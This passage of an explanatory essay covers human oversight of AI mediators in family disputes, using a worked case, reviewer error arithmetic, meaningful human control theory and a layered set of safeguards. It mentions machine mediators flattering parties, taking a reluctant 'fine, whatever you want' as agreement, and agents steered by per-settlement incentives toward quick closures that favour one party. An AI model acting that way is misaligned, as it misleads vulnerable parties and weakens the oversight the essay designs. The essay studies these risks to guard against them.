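There is some support for having people reach their own view before they see the machine's, and for warning them about particular answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial that planted errors in the ChatGPT-5.1 advice given to 72 doctors. Some doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, which combined ratings from three different language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Traffic lights would help less with Jon, because three models that read the same four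 words could all give him a green light.

### When review makes things worse

Suppose a machine mediator makes a serious error in 50 of 1,000 sessions. A reviewer checks every session and corrects 40% of the errors, but also wrongly overrides the machine in 3% of the 950 sound sessions. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for mediation.

The reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 errors but wrongly changes 3% of the 950 correct judgements, which adds about 28 new errors. The total is now about 58, eight more than without the reviewer.

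In general, let e be the share of sessions in which the machine errs, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of sound sessions that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e)

In the example, the left side is 0.020 and the right side is 0.0285. The reviewer would have to catch more than 57% of the errors, or wrongly override fewer than 2.1% of the sound sessions. The condition gets harder to meet as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more sound sessions to spoil:

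| Machine errors per 1,000 sessions | Highest wrong-override rate at which a reviewer who catches 40% still helps |
|---|---|
| 200 | 10% |
| 50 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.4% |

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a case in which a second opinion did slightly more harm than good, although the machine was advising people, not the other way round. Pathologists made 560 assessments with AI advice and changed their first answer to match it in 67. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one.

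The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they aren't. If missing Jon's fear does ten times as much harm as wrongly interrupting a sound agreement, the 20 errors caught easily outweigh the 28 new ones. The reviewer in the example does more good than harm once a missed error is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrong override.

A service should limit the harm its reviewers' mistakes can do. If a reviewer can only approve or reject a settlement, a wrong override may send a contented couple to court. If the reviewer's first step is a private phone call to each person, a wrong override wastes only ten minutes, so the reviewer can step in often, even if many of the calls prove unnecessary.

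### Control that a person can answer for

A service also has to decide what it means for a person to be in control. In an influential 2018 contribution to the debate about autonomous weapons, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that a person can have "meaningful human control" of a machine without operating it or approving each action, if two conditions hold.

The first, tracking, requires the machine to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to change its behaviour when those reasons change. They illustrate a failure with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its test pictures, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so a husky in snow would have fooled it. A machine mediator that treats a short, polite reply as consent could fail in the same way. It would be right about most couples but wrong about Jon,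 because it responds to his phrasing and not to whether he agrees.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who understands the machine's capabilities and possible effects, and who accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies both conditions to organisations. A system that runs by itself, with people able to intervene only in extreme cases, does not meet the tracking condition. A service fails on tracing if the manager named as responsible neither understands the system nor can change it.

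Tracing is meant to close the responsibility gap, but it can fail even when everyone is competent, if no one person both knows the system's limits and accepts responsibility for the session. The developers may know that their model hardly recognises fear, but assume that the mediator will watch for it. The mediator accepts responsibility for the session, but assumes that the software would have flagged a frightened man.

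A nominal overseer can also become a scapegoat. Green gives the example of a Black man in Detroit whom the police arrested after facial recognition software falsely matched him. The companies behind the software blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A mediation company could likewise blame a junior supervisor for its system's mistakes.

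Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee a good result. If a service wants quick settlements and its machine reliably delivers them, the machine is under meaningful human control, but Jon still loses his home. The theory doesn't specify whose reasons the machine should respond to.

### What makes mediation hard to supervise

A supervisor of a machine mediator has less evidence to work with than a doctor who checks a diagnosis. Sessions are confidential, so few outsiders see a mistake and colleagues can't easily learn from it. Harm may look like agreement, as it does with Jon. There is usually no correct answer to compare with the machine's. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check.

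Timing is also a problem. A reviewer who has to approve every message slows the chat, and one who reads along sees each message only after Mara and Jon have seen it. An alarm can also come too late to act on. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, and The Parliament Magazine reports that the car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the crash. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, long enough for the operator's attention to lapse.

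Mediation is slow enough for a person to step in, and most mistakes can be reversed until somebody signs. A service can therefore send routine messages immediately and hold for human review the few that are hard to undo, such as a proposed division or a statement that the parties have agreed.

### Three assistants that make more work

Garcia Ayala and colleagues used their interviews with mediators to sketch three AI agents, then examined what each would require of the mediator. Nobody has built or tested these agents, so the problems the researchers identified are predictions, though reasonable ones.

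The mediators settle on a strategy with the planning agent beforehand, and it privately alerts them if they depart from it. The idea came from a school where Caleb was mediating between Central American and Armenian students. His junior colleague Jose chatted with the Central American students in Spanish slang, got caught up in the emotion and began telling students they had behaved wrongly. The Armenian students withdrew. An agent could have warned Jose, but it would also have flagged the slang, which was helping him win the students' trust. He would also have had to deal with the alert as well as the students at a delicate moment.

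The visualisation agent displays each side's position and the range in which a deal seems possible. Noah could use it to show that an obstructive lawyer's demands are extreme. But the agent can't distinguish a bluff from a real need, so an extreme demand would shrink the range on the screen even if it were a bluff. Noah would then have to either leave the misleading range on display or remove the lawyer's figure and appear to take sides.

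The screening agent interviews each party, analyses their words, voice and face, and tells the mediator to stop if the risk of abuse passes a threshold. It could block the quick exit that some of Ana's clients knowingly choose. It could also rate a calm abuser as cooperative and a distressed victim as unstable, and the mediator would then have to defend the victim against the software's assessment.

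In each case the mediator has to watch the agent, explain it to the parties and sometimes resist it. The consultations with a live assistant that Cusacovich and colleagues studied took 10.7% longer, which gives a rough idea of the extra time involved. Garcia Ayala and colleagues suggest that they may have given the agents too large a role. A mediator could instead ask a tool to show any evidence of coercion in the session, and then judge that evidence herself. This would only help if she thinks to ask.

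### Whose values come first?

The agents also have to put somebody's values first. Caleb cared most about impartiality and Jose about rapport, and no setting could have satisfied both. The parties, the institution that hosts the mediation and whoever pays for it may each want something different.

If nobody chooses what a mediation agent should optimise for, the business model will probably determine it. Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that a company paid for each agreement may build an agent that closes cases quickly, which favours the party that can decide fastest. An agent that developers judge by mediators' satisfaction may learn to side with the mediator. In Mara and Jon's case, either incentive could lead the agent to accept Jon's reply.

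A human reviewer doesn't automatically correct this. The professionals in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. A reviewer whose employer counts settlements will feel the same pressure.

A service therefore needs to write down its order of priorities and share it with the parties. A defensible order puts safety first, then each party's free and informed decision, then the mediator's preferred style, and the payer's wish for speed last. Payment shouldn't depend on whether the parties settle. Safety can still conflict with free choice, as it does for Ana's clients, and a person has to resolve that conflict with the client.

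### Before the talks

No single check will catch most failures. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises research by Gaudeul and colleagues, recommends moving from individual oversight to a system of technical and organisational measures. Suppose Mara and Jon use a service with such a system.

Oversight begins with intake, when a trained person talks to Mara and Jon separately before the machine sends a message and asks about specific acts, such as threats or control of money. This can catch coercion, as well as people who can't cope with a typed negotiation or don't want to mediate. The evidence for human intake is fairly good, because people disclose much more violence when asked directly. If the service also uses a machine screen, the interviewer should record her own view before she sees its result.

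Intake takes a lot of staff time, and many human mediators already skip it. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% held no substantive conversations with the parties before a civil session. In family cases, where safety matters most, the figure was 61%.

Jon tells the interviewer that he isn't afraid of Mara, but that he hates arguments and usually lets her have her way. That isn't enough to refuse the case, but the interviewer asks for his permission to pass this on to the mediator responsible for the session.

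### During the talks

The next safeguard limits what the machine may say. It may ask questions, summarise and explain the procedure, but it needs the mediator's approval to propose terms. It may not tell either party that they are right, describe anyone's feelings, repeat a confidence or announce an agreement. These limits guard against flattery, leaks, pressure and false settlements.

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* found that rewritten instructions more than halved the share of flattering messages, which is some evidence that such limits work. The system's checker also had to reject any message that accepted a vague answer, but this rule only helps if the machine detects that an answer like "fine, whatever you want" is vague. The limits also make the machine stiffer, sometimes delay a useful suggestion, and may make users like the machine less.

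So the machine can't congratulate the couple when Jon types his reply. As in every case, it writes that the mediator will talk to each of them before anything becomes final.

Alarms can catch threats, open distress and a malfunctioning machine, and they should go to a particular person who has the power to stop the session. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that operators have the authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, a maximum workload for each shift and no other tasks while they supervise. This is official guidance and doesn't prove that the arrangement works. The arrangement also means paying people to wait for alarms, and the service has to track how many alarms needed attention.

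In this case, Mara's sharp messages raise an alarm, so the mediator opens the chat, reads on, and reaches Jon's quiet answer, which raised no alarm. This is partly luck, because nothing would have drawn the mediator's attention if Mara had been coldly polite.

Either party can also ask for a human at any time. This catches problems that only the party knows about, such as a machine that keeps misunderstanding him or a topic he won't discuss with software. Parties can use this right in practice only if the service has enough mediators to answer within minutes. Green doubts the value of such rights when they apply only after a decision, because people have to know about them, have the means to use them, and ask after the harm has happened. A button that works during the session avoids the last of these problems, but it still depends on the person in trouble to press it, and Jon doesn't.

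### Before anyone signs

A frightened or exhausted person may not ask for help, so the service has to offer it unprompted. It waits a week after the parties reach terms, and then a human mediator speaks to each of them alone. The wait gives them time to reconsider terms they accepted in haste or because they were tired. The conversation can reveal that one of them gave in, misunderstood the terms or can't live with them.

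The mediator should read the terms and note her own doubts before she opens the machine's summary. She also has to talk to Jon, because a reviewer who reads only the chat has the same four words as the machine. For terms with large or lasting effects, the EDPS's checklist suggests having more than one person review the decision independently.

Support for a cooling-off period comes from professional practice and common sense rather than from experiments in mediation. But a week's wait gives Mara time to pressure Jon at home, and it delays people who urgently want to leave. After a private conversation, the mediator should be able to shorten the period for someone in the position of Ana's clients. Waiting for a lawyer can also drag on, as it did in the one of Ivy's cases that reopened a year later.

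A week later, the mediator asks Jon how the division would work for him in six months. He says he hasn't looked for a flat, then adds that he can't really afford one. He had wanted to keep the home but saw no point in saying so. He may be resigned or afraid, and the mediator now has time to find out. She asks what happens at home when he disagrees with Mara, and whether he wants to continue the mediation. If he does, she can suggest separate sessions, and she tells Mara only what he has agreed to share.

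He might also have said again that everything was fine. Then the agreement would go ahead, and only later checks could reveal the mistake.

### After the settlement

Auditors look for patterns that nobody can see in a single session, such as a machine that presses the quieter party harder or a reviewer who approves everything. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling a fixed share of records, such as 10%, that includes different kinds of outcome. For mediation, that means auditing smooth settlements as well as complaints. Auditors need access to confidential material, so the service has to get the parties' consent beforehand and remove names where it can.

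An audit will rarely help a particular couple whose session went wrong. If 50 of 1,000 sessions go wrong, a random 10% sample will contain about five of them, and an auditor who recognises 40% of errors will find about two.

EDPS's checklist proposes tracking how often people override the machine, but auditors also need to know how many of those overrides were correct. The reviewer in the earlier example overrode nearly 50 sessions in 1,000, which looks diligent, but more than half of those sessions were sound. A service that set a target for overrides would increase their number without making them more accurate.

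Planted cases give a better measure. The checklist recommends adding simulated anomalies to operators' work, where this harms nobody, and recording how accurately and quickly they respond. A mediation service could hire actors to play couples, and tell some to give in out of fear and others because they are content. Since the service would know the right answer, it could estimate how many errors its reviewers catch and how many sound sessions they disrupt. Acted fear may be easier to spot than real fear, so the results would probably overstate the reviewers' accuracy.

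The service should run this test before it opens, and publish the results. Green similarly proposes that before using an algorithm, a government agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval. The EDPS checklist adds that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, nobody should deploy it until its developers have fixed it.

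The last safeguard, contacting both parties some months later, is the only one that can show whether the agreement has lasted and whether each person still wants it. The evidence for it is thin, but Ivy learned about the abuse in one of her cases only because the husband wrote to her after the session. Many people won't reply, and those who do may regret a fair deal or defend a bad one. A message about the settlement could also put someone in danger if a controlling partner reads it, so the service should agree with each person during intake on a safe way to contact them.

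If Jon had kept quiet until the follow-up, he might explain why he gave up the home only when he was already sleeping on a friend's sofa. That would be too late to prevent the harm, and he might need a court to undo the agreement. The service can help only if it has kept a record of what its machine wrote to him and someone there has the authority to help him challenge the settlement and to withdraw the machine.
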